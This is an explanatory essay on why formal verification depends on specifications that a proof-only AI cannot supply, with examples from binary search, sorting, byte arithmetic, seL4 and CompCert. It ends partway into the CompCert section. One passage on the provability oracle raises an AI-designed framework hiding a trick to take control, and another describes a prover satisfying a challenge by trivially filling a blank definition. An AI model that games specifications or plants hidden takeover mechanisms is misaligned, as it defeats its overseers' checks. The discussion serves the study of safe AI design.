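# Why formal verification needs specifications that a proof-only AI cannot supply

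## What a machine-checked proof says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a chip or another engineered system has a precisely stated property. A proof can cover all possible inputs at once, including cases that no tester thought of, while testing tries them one at a time. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a C compiler (CompCert) this way. The method stayed a specialty for decades because writing the proofs took years of expert labor, but AI systems can now do much of that writing.

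### The system, its surroundings and the property

A verification problem has three inputs. S is a description of the system, such as the text of a program or the layout of a circuit. E is an environment model, which contains the proof's assumptions about everything around the system, from the processor it runs on to the people who use it. Φ is the property the system must have. A successful verification proves a theorem of the form "S satisfies Φ whenever E holds." A failed one often produces a counterexample, which is a possible run of the system that satisfies E but violates Φ.

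E and Φ together make up the specification, the formal statements that a proof starts from and cannot confirm. The requirement is what people want from the system, usually stated in ordinary language. Somebody has to translate the requirement into Φ and decide what goes into E. If E is false of the real machine, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that machine.

This happened with binary search. To find a name in an alphabetical list, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in *Programming Pearls*, and tested it too. Twenty years later Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it was broken. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest positions still in play and halves the sum. In languages such as C and Java, an integer has a fixed size, and a sum too large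 for it overflows, as Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) explains. With the usual 32 bits, the largest integer is 2,147,483,647, so the positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000 add up to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. Bentley's reasoning held for mathematical integers, because its E, which nobody had written out, included the assumption that the machine's integers have no upper limit.

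### Proof assistants, kernels and the trusted base

Bentley made his argument on paper, but most large verification projects now use a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written by people or AI systems. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples.

Rocq users rarely write out each inference. Instead, they use tactics, small programs that build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in a minimal logical language. A compact program called the kernel then checks the term against the theorem, as Rocq's *Core language* describes. The French cybersecurity agency's report, ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria*, concludes that finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks, and that only the checking matters for trust. A proof can therefore come from any source. In *Prediction*, the computer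 scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) notes that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The kernel therefore has to be correct, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel was found to have a bug. A malicious program could make it accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes to the release that fixed it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now ships with four additional kernels and that a user can run the same proof through all of them. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent. This means that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out a proof of False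 as long as set theory itself is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so trust in con-leche still depends partly on that kernel. This would matter only if a bug in the official kernel had let an error through in this particular proof, which seems unlikely.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler. To reduce that risk, the Lean team translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, refines the original. A refinement proof shows that a more abstract description, here con-leche's checking algorithm, allows every behavior of a detailed system, here the Rust program. Any guarantee that covers everything the abstract description allows therefore covers the detailed system too. Engineers stack such proofs, from a mathematical description down through source code to machine code, but whoever writes the topmost description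 has nothing more abstract to check it against.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the tools that translate a program into logic or machine code, the environment model and the stated property. Better kernels reduce only the checker's part of this base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what a user must still trust after the strictest check Lean offers, including that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure and the theorem is stated correctly. Similarly, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* tells readers who are nervous about the seL4 proof that the assumptions about hardware and low-level code are much more likely to cause trouble than the prover.

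A theorem of pure mathematics needs no E, but its statement can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead the author to recheck it. A statement that demands too little is worse, because it can be proved and no failure alerts the author to the error.

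### Sorting a list

Suppose a team wants a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order". The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* makes "in order" exact with three rules:

- the empty list is in order;
- a list with one entry is in order;
- a list that begins with x and then y is in order if x ≤ y and the list from y onward is in order.

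The property Φ is then: for every input list, the output is in order.

A program could ignore its input and always return the empty list. Under the opening rule, its output would be in order for every input. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of this, and the theorem would be true even though the program is useless.

Adding a requirement that the output have the same length as the input does not fix the specification. A slide from a University of Washington programming course, *Another classic mis-specification*, shows a loop that meets this requirement by overwriting the n entries of an array with the numbers 1 to n. The result is in order and has the right length, but the original data is lost. Requiring the output to contain the same set of values as the input, instead of the same length, is also too weak. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4,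 5, 6, 9, dropping four entries as duplicates. Even both requirements together are too weak, since they allow 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, which has eleven entries and the right set of values.

What the team needs is the condition that the output be a rearrangement of the input, or in the usual term a permutation: a list that one can reach from the input by swapping neighboring entries some finite number of times. The full specification is

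for every list l: f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is in order.

For whole numbers, this specification determines the output. Any collection of numbers has exactly one arrangement in increasing order, so two programs that meet the specification return the same answer on every input.

The sorting specification stops being complete when the entries are names. In its standard for sorting text, Unicode (2018) notes that Swedish puts z before ö and German puts ö before z. German also has two orders of its own, since dictionaries put "of" before "öf" and phone books put "öf" before "of". The same correctness proof works for any of these orders, because it uses little more than the fact that, of any two entries, at least one may come before the other. The right order depends on who will look things up in the list, so proving cannot supply it, even though it would take only a single line in a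 table to specify.

General-purpose specifications leave some terms undefined. UT Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* requires that if x precedes y in the output, either they have the same key or the key of x "comes before" the key of y. The key is the part of an entry to sort by, and someone has to supply both the key and the order from outside. If the prover may supply them, it can give every entry the same key, and then a program that returns its input unchanged passes. The documentation for *Comparator*, a Lean checking tool, warns about the same trick in mathematics. A challenge might ask the solver to fill in a blank X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does, in the hope of getting back "true" or "false". The solver can fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof immediate. The documentation therefore asks for an additional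 verifier, possibly a human, whenever a challenge leaves a definition blank.

Other facts about the users matter too. A clerk who sorts invoices by date and then by customer probably expects each customer's invoices to stay in date order. That takes a stable sort, which keeps entries with equal keys in their original order, and the specification above does not require one for records. It also sets no limit on running time. Insertion sort, the routine that *Software Foundations* verifies, can need about half a trillion comparisons for a list of a million entries, and whether that is acceptable depends on how long the users can wait. The proof also relies on an E, as Bentley's did. It assumes that numbers have no upper limit and that lists never run out of memory. Bloch found that the overflow bug affects mergesort, a faster sorting routine, just as much as binary search.

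### Specifications and intermediate statements

The proof that insertion sort meets its specification contains further formal statements, which have a different standing from the specification. Insertion sort takes the entries one by one and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The proof therefore relies on a lemma that inserting a number a into an ordered list gives an ordered list. The lemma's proof compares a with the first entry, h. If a ≤ h, then a goes in front and the rest stays as it was. Otherwise h stays in front and a is inserted into the remainder, which ends up in order by the same argument applied to a shorter list. The entry after h is then either a or the entry that followed h before, and h is no larger than either. A second lemma states that insertion adds the new number and leaves the contents otherwise unchanged. The theorem follows from the two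 lemmas by going through the input one entry at a time.

Lemmas of this sort are intermediate statements that the proof both proves and uses, so nobody has to trust them or even read them. If the author gets one wrong, the proof fails at that point. A wrong definition of "in order" causes no such failure, as the program with the empty list showed.

The same statement can be part of the specification in one proof and an intermediate statement in another, so its form doesn't show which it is. Software Foundations also gives a definition of order that compares any two positions in the list instead of only neighbors. Proving insertion sort correct directly from that definition is significantly harder, so the chapter advises inventing the neighbor-by-neighbor definition and proving that it implies the other. The neighbor-by-neighbor definition, which was part of the specification above, is an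 intermediate statement in this proof. A prover can therefore be very inventive with definitions without ever writing a specification.

Lean users can keep theorem statements and their proofs in separate files. The Lean Language Reference describes a process in which a trusted party writes a challenge file containing the theorem statements and the definitions they use. An untrusted party returns a solution file containing the proofs and any lemmas they need. A tool then checks that the theorem statements, and all the definitions they depend on, match exactly in both files.

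The definitions that fix a theorem's meaning can be a small fraction of the code behind it. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, and by Xena's count around 5,600 of those hold the definitions that fix what the theorem means. A reader who wants to know what Axiom proved has to study only those 5,600 lines. Readers can also overrate a result by assuming that the Lean code proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the Lean code proves only a corollary of it. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "checked in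 Lean" to mean that the main theorem was checked.

### An AI that only proves

A proof-only AI receives formal statements and returns formal proofs or refutations, with no other knowledge of the world. A kernel can accept or reject each answer, so nobody has to take the answers on trust. This makes the design attractive to people who worry about what a less confined AI might do. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as training itself to prove statements in Lean, came close to this design, but it contains a pre-trained language model, so it was not fully confined to mathematics.

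Kleppmann expects that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part will be getting the specification right. He can imagine AI agents helping with that too, by translating between ordinary and formal language. Their success would not count against the claim that a proof-only AI could not write a specification, because such agents have read a great deal about the world. Writing a specification takes knowledge of the hardware a system runs on, its surroundings and what people want from it. An AI confined to mathematics would lack that knowledge, though it could still prove that a system meets a specification it was given.

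## Why a proof cannot show that its own specification is right

A proof derives a conclusion from assumptions by fixed rules, which guarantee that the conclusion holds in every structure where all the assumptions hold. A structure is any collection of objects together with a meaning for each symbol, such as the whole numbers with "+" meaning addition. Most sets of assumptions hold in many structures, and a proof applies equally to all of them, so it cannot show which one matches a particular machine.

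Logic can rule out a set of assumptions only when they contradict each other, since then no structure satisfies them all. But two consistent sets can contradict each other, and valid proofs can still be built from either one.

### One program on two chips

Suppose a program brightens a photograph by adding an amount y to each pixel's brightness x, a whole number from 0 to 255 stored in one byte. If x is 200 and y is 100, the sum is too large for the byte, and chips commonly handle this in one of two ways. Wrapping addition starts again at 0 after 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44, while saturating addition stops at 255. Subtraction can likewise wrap from 0 to 255 or stop at 0.

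An engineer can turn either kind of arithmetic into an environment model. Neither model contains a contradiction, because anyone could write out its complete table of 65,536 sums, and that table is a structure in which the assumptions hold. Yet the two models lead to opposite results about the same program:

| Property | If addition wraps around | If addition saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening never makes a pixel darker: x + y ≥ x | False: 200 + 100 = 44 | Provable |
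| Subtracting y again restores the pixel: (x + y) − y = x | Provable | False: 200 + 100 = 255, and 255 − 100 = 155 |

Both proofs are short. With saturation, the result is either the true sum or 255, and both are at least x. With wraparound, adding y and then subtracting it gives x again, because it moves y steps forward and y steps back around a circle of 256 numbers. A kernel would accept both proofs and both counterexamples. Somebody has to read the chip's manual or have the chip add 200 and 100 to find out which ones apply to a given camera.

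A more detailed environment model would not help, because both tables already give the result of every possible addition, and the chip may follow either one.

Logic cannot determine which property is right either. People who brighten photographs don't want a light pixel to turn dark, so they would pick the property in the top row. A program that steers a ship might divide the compass into 256 steps, where 200 + 100 should be 44 because the count starts again at north.

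### From the machine to the requirement

Software engineers met the same gap when they asked how a program could satisfy a customer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* lists for its students, separate two kinds of statement. Indicative statements describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Optative statements describe it as people would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge is indicative, while requirements are optative. So is what Zave and Jackson call a specification, a property that programmers can implement directly. They use that word only for the behavior required of the machine, which is Φ, and their domain knowledge corresponds to E. If R is the requirement in formal terms, their condition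 for success is

E, Φ ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that the statements on the left are enough to prove the one on the right. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to critics of verification, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989) imagines an airport control tower program that clears airplanes to land. R is that the airplanes land safely. Φ is that the program clears an airplane only after receiving a signal that the previous one has landed and left the runway. Whether the program meets Φ is a mathematical question about its text. Getting from Φ to R requires an E that covers the sensors, the radio, the airplanes and the obedience of the pilots. E must also include the assumption that every airplane in the area uses the system. If a stray airplane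 lands on the same runway, R can fail even if the program meets Φ.

McCarthy compared Φ to commanding someone to do something and R to getting them to do it. In his view, whether a program meets R is a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes. A prover that has such a theory can check the Zave–Jackson condition, which is useful because the check fails if the engineers left out a necessary assumption. But E is one of the premises, so a successful check gives no evidence that E is true. R is also now a formula, and somebody has to judge whether it states what the airport wanted.

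The condition also suggests a way to divide the work between people and a proof-only AI. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a specification gives an implementer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". A proof-only AI could be that implementer, and it would need to know nothing about runways beyond what is in the formulas, because people who know about runways would already have worked out Φ.

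### Errors that the program and the specification share

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not thought of.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used this case to ask what a correctness proof would have changed. He explained that designers begin with a model of the world and write both the program and the specification in its terms. If the model omits the moon, so will the program and the specification, and a proof that they agree will still succeed. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency"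 between two formal descriptions. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't show whether a model matches the world, because they run inside the model too.

Wladislaw Turski, another computer scientist, similarly called a specification "a theory with two models", one in the program and one in the application. A prover can establish that the theory holds of the program, but whether it holds of the application is a matter of fact. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, wrote in *A somewhat open letter to Wladislaw M.Turski* that the phrase distressed him, and that he thought it pointless to ask whether the planets are a model of Newton's equations or the equations a model of the planets.

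Smith argues that even careful designers could have made a mistake like the one at Thule, using a refrigerator contract as an example. The buyer's contract requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power and at most half a cubic meter of space. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. The contract can also be too strict, since a good refrigerator fails the temperature clause if someone unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. Real contracts work because the people who read them have common sense, which a proof-only AI working only from the text would lack.

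Smith's 1985 paper also lists program size as an obstacle, because verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred lines. Projects such as seL4 and CompCert have since verified much larger programs. Their proofs still depend on models of the machine, so an omission from the model, like that of the moon in Smith's example, can still go undetected.

### Fetzer's attack and the replies

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, and that nobody would read long, dull proofs about programs. Proof assistants have largely removed this problem, since a kernel checks every step. In *Program verification*, published in 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer raised an objection that no kernel can remove. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs,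 which cause a physical machine to do things. Deduction can settle what an algorithm does, but people learn what a physical machine will do from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory.

The article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a parody, because verifiers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised one in 1969, when he wrote that deduction from a program's text could reveal, in principle, all the consequences of executing it.

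The logician Jon Barwise had quoted that sentence in a review of the dispute, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to say that the quotation left out four of Hoare's words, "in any given environment". In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and the correspondence that followed it, Barwise answered that "environment" could mean two things. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and nobody can prove such a program correct. If it means a mathematical model of them, the proof is possible, but it is only as useful as the model is accurate.

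W. R. Bevier and two colleagues defended the accuracy of the models. They argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejects such models has to reject physics too. Barwise mostly agreed about computers, since people build them and understand them well, but he worried more about modeling everything around them. A model of the user might have to cover her beliefs about the program, what she wants from it and whether she can use a mouse quickly. Barwise thought modeling the solar system would be easy by comparison.

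By the end, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. They had disagreed much more about what verifiers promised than about what a proof establishes. Fetzer insisted in a later message that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is also what Barwise and McCarthy called it. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is nearly Smith's wording. The blogger egdaylight quotes the line from her column on software safety.

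### The provability oracle

AI safety researchers reached the same point while looking for a powerful AI that people could use safely. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, is a dialogue in which Alice proposes safe designs and Bob looks for flaws in them. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects that its answers could manipulate their readers. Alice keeps restricting the AI until it outputs only proofs, from the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory, of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it.

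Bob agrees that this might work, but thinks it is now useless. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of safe AI. Its researchers almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove. Bob estimates that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's field only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work in that field is thinking up the theorems.

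Alice then asks whether the oracle could suggest theorems as well. Bob refuses, because an AI framework the oracle designed might contain a hidden trick that lets it take control. This is a separate reason not to let the prover write specifications, and it would apply even if the prover were good at writing them.

The idea came up again in September 2021, when Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, finding it would become the obvious line of research. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post that collects these remarks, quotes his example, in which aliens promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. The example includes aliens because somebody has to turn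 "save the world" into a statement about numbers. An AI might find the proof with many shallow patterns learned through self-play and a very deep search, without planning or reasoning about people. Yudkowsky thought this could be much easier to build than a general agent, though he wasn't sure.

The post also proposes uses that don't need aliens. A theorem prover could earn money in fields such as finance or materials science to fund an international organization that watches for dangerous AI research. Someone would first have to define the tasks formally. But the post says few people look for such uses, partly because doing so takes a deep understanding of both mathematics and the field in question.

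*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives twenty more uses, but its oracle accepts problems stated about as loosely as in a Math Olympiad and formalizes them itself. Readers objected that this is no longer a theorem prover, since a prover normally starts from a formal statement. The uses differ a lot in how much they depend on things outside mathematics. One is to prove the Collatz conjecture, which concerns only whole numbers. Another is to find the trading algorithm that earns the most when tested on past prices. That problem is well-defined given the data, but expecting the algorithm to make money means assuming that future prices will behave like past ones. A third is a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", which would first require someone to define those three words. The list's author guessed that two or three of the uses were practical, and replied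 that the list was only meant to show that provers would help at least a little, which the objections do not refute.

### How far the argument reaches

People cannot choose the right specification by logic alone either. An engineer cannot deduce whether a chip wraps around, and Smith stresses that both people and computers reason from partial models. But the engineer can read the manual and test the chip. A proof-only AI by definition cannot, while an AI that could do both would be no worse off than the engineer.

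A prover that cannot observe the world can still draft parts of a specification. Given Bentley's binary search and the fact that the machine's integers have 32 bits, it could work out that the program is correct only if no list has more than 1,073,741,824 entries. Nobody had written that assumption down, but once it is stated, someone who knows the users can say whether it holds. For the brightening program, the prover could compare the two environment models and find that they give different results for 200 + 100. The engineer would then only have to run that addition to choose between them.

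Drafting a specification gets harder when the prover has to come up with the environment models itself. Each of the 65,536 sums of two bytes could have any of 256 results, so there are 256 to the power of 65,536 possible addition tables, and none contains a contradiction. Wraparound and saturation have short descriptions, so a prover that tried short descriptions first might reach both fairly early, but it would have no evidence about which one the chip uses.

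The argument also does not require one system to do both jobs. Jackson's implementer can build from a specification that someone else wrote, and whoever wrote it does not need to be able to prove anything.

This also doesn't show that specifying is most of the work. Bob's estimate comes from a field that was still looking for its basic concepts, whereas one addition settled the question about the chip. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, reports that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which people will use the system, but that finding doesn't measure how much work specifying takes. Leveson's column says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, which could be true even if specifications were short and quick to write. For example, the designers at Thule could probably have added the moon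 to their model in an afternoon if anyone had thought of it.

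## How much of seL4 and CompCert was specification

The specification was a small fraction of the text in both the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler projects, according to the sizes their teams published. The seL4 team also published how long the parts took. Writing the main specification took 4 person-months out of roughly 270, but those 4 don't include the 24 person-months spent on a prototype, where the team worked out much of what the specification would describe.

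### What each layer of seL4 states

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept only the functions that need such access and left the rest, including nearly all device drivers, to ordinary programs. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof in Isabelle that connects three descriptions of the kernel:

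- The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, down to the binary format of its arguments and the error messages, but not how the kernel does it.
- The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote a prototype kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
- The C code is a faster version of the prototype, which the team rewrote by hand.

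The scheduler shows how the three differ. It decides which thread, or sequence of instructions, runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does no work. The executable specification specifies that the kernel searches its queues from the highest priority to the lowest, and that threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

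Two refinement proofs link the layers. For each, the team defined when a state of the more detailed kernel corresponds to a state of the more abstract one. They then showed that whenever the two kernels are in corresponding states and the detailed one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that makes their states correspond again. Together, the proofs show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

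The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler would translate the C code correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that removed this assumption by using automated tools to prove that the compiled machine code matches the C code.

The abstract specification is specification in the sense of a statement that the proof cannot confirm, but not all of these layers are. The executable specification, despite its name, is an intermediate statement, because an error in it that mattered would make one of the refinement proofs fail. The formal account of what C programs mean was part of E in 2009, since the proof applied to the real kernel only if the compiler interpreted C the same way. The comparison with machine code later made this account an intermediate statement too. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick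 and colleagues, explains that even if the compiler had a defect, the comparison would succeed if the account of C described that defect correctly, and the rest of the proof would allow for it.

E now had to include a model of ARM machine instructions instead. Researchers at Cambridge had already written one, so seL4's figures do not include the work of writing that part of the specification.

### Sizes and person-months

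The sizes below come from the 2009 paper and the effort figures from the 2014 account, which calls the ones for these parts rough, conservative estimates.

| Part of the project | Size | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 24 |
| Setting up the translation into the executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle (generated) | 3 |
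| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 2 |
| Proof linking the abstract and executable specifications | 110,000 lines of Isabelle | 96 |
| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | 55,000 lines of Isabelle | 36 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and frameworks | not counted separately | 108 |

The abstract specification took about 1.5 percent of the 273 person-months. Excluding work on reusable tools, its share was 2.4 percent. The proof had about 34 lines for each line of the specification.

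Most of the proof labor, including 80 percent of the effort on the larger refinement proof, went into finding and proving invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every kernel operation. One group of invariants concerns memory. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that give them the right to use an object such as a block of memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects inside. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer in a tree of capabilities.

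To show that this is enough, the team proved that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that a capability for an object inside a free block must sit below that block's own capability in the tree. So if the block's capability has nothing below it, no object inside the block is in use.

The team proved more than 150 invariants. They concern the kernel's own data structures, so a proof-only AI could look for them using only the code and the specification.

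In the late 1970s, a group at UCLA ran into the same imbalance when it tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years, the group had finished 90 percent of the specification and 20 percent of the proofs.

### Why the published totals differ

Accounts of the effort behind seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things. The figure of 11 covers only the proofs about seL4 itself. Adding 9 for tools and 0.5 for the two specifications gives 20.5, and adding 2.2 for the prototype and the C code gives 22.7.

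Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, gives 25 person-years on its *Proof Statistics* page as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that this total includes exploratory work and models that the team later did not use, and puts the verification of the kernel itself at about 12. The slides for Klein's 2010 talk, *Large-scale proof and libraries in Isabelle/HOL*, list 12 for the kernel proof, 10 for frameworks, 2 for the Haskell design and a few months for writing and testing the C code, for a total of a little over 24. Toby (2015), a team member, wrote on the seL4 mailing list that 25 was a raw total and that people should use the 2014 account instead.

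Line counts vary for similar reasons. The two refinement proofs have 165,000 lines, which fits the "more than 150,000" given in *Experience Report* by Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone. Libraries and generated proofs bring the total to 200,000, or about 3,500 printed pages. The 2014 account gives 480,000 lines and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* gives over 600,000, because the team had added proofs about security and about programs that run on the kernel.

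The abstract specification took 4 person-months, which is a small share of either total (1.3 percent of 25 person-years or 3 percent of 11).

### Errors that the proofs found in the specifications

Some of the time in the table's proof rows went into improving the specifications. During the larger refinement proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half fixed errors, such as missing checks on what users send to the kernel, and the rest made the proof easier. According to Klein's slides, there were roughly 150 errors in each specification and 160 in the C code.

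The seL4 proof could expose errors in the abstract specification because the project had two descriptions of the same kernel. The kernel team wrote the prototype, and the verification team wrote the abstract specification partly independently. Where the two disagreed, the refinement proof failed, and people worked out which one to change. A proof-only AI could also have found these disagreements, but it could not always have determined which description was wrong, since changing either one would remove the conflict. The proof would not have exposed an error that both teams had made.

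Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof then found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone forgot to update. For example, ARM's interrupt controller uses the value 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one check tested for NULL, which stands for zero, instead.

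The code also led to changes in the specifications. The C proof prompted 34 changes that made implementation limits visible to users, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. The programmers had chosen these limits while writing the C code, before they were added to the specification.

### Later specifications took a larger share

The abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, but it is still long enough for mistakes to go unnoticed. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, and that people can prove further properties about it. The team later proved such properties, which are much shorter than the abstract specification and closer to what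 people want from a kernel. The team recorded each contributor's weekly effort on these proofs.

Integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, while confidentiality, which means that no program can learn another's data without permission, took 40.7. Part of the difference comes from the scheduler. The abstract specification let the kernel pick any thread that was ready to run. A kernel that picked thread A when a secret bit was 0 and thread B when it was 1 would have met the specification, even though anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the secret. The team had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and then repair the existing proofs. The two tasks together took 18.5 person-months, but the 2014 account does not separate them, so it does not show how much of that time was spent on specification.

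The team also wrote a description of the kernel purely in terms of which capabilities each program holds. They spent 7.2 person-months writing it and 17.2 proving that the abstract specification refines it. Specification took 30 percent of the effort, far more than the abstract specification's share of the original project. One reason may be that the new proof could build on existing tools and invariants. If so, specification will take a larger share of the effort wherever proving gets easier, even if writing the specification takes no longer than before.

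### What seL4 assumes and what has gone wrong since

The proof covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The rest is boot code, which the team assumes to be correct. The seL4 project lists the other assumptions that remain now that the machine code has a proof of its own:

- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
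- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent translations of memory addresses.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- For confidentiality only, secrets cannot leak through channels that the model omits. The project knows this to be false, because programs can sometimes infer secrets from how long an operation takes.

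The team also admits a weakness in how it treats the kernel's own view of memory. It proved the conditions it thought necessary for this view to be accurate, but Isabelle did not require the list to be complete.

The 2009 hardware model is short. It covers sixteen operations, such as resetting the timer or emptying a cache, with as few assumptions as possible about each. For example, one operation reads a register that records why a memory access failed. The only assumption is that reading it leaves memory unchanged, and the result can be anything. A proof that holds for every result also holds for the one the chip returns, so the engineers had less to specify correctly.

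According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They have also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version.

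That record is good evidence that the code matches its specification, but code that followed a bad specification would have no functional correctness defects either. The project therefore also tests verified code to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

The confidentiality proof revealed many ways for information to pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. None of these channels violated the specification. The team changed the scheduler, but otherwise dealt with the channels by adding conditions on how users must configure the kernel, which made E longer.

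An outside test covered the kernel together with its assumptions and configuration. In a program run by DARPA, the American military research agency, Boeing put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers received full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel but could not break out of it to affect the rest of the helicopter. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the program's test vehicles.

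### In CompCert, the specification is the meaning of two languages

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. CompCert's specification fits in one sentence: the translated program must behave as the original would. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes it as

for all S, C and B: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, where B is not "going wrong", then C ⇓ B.

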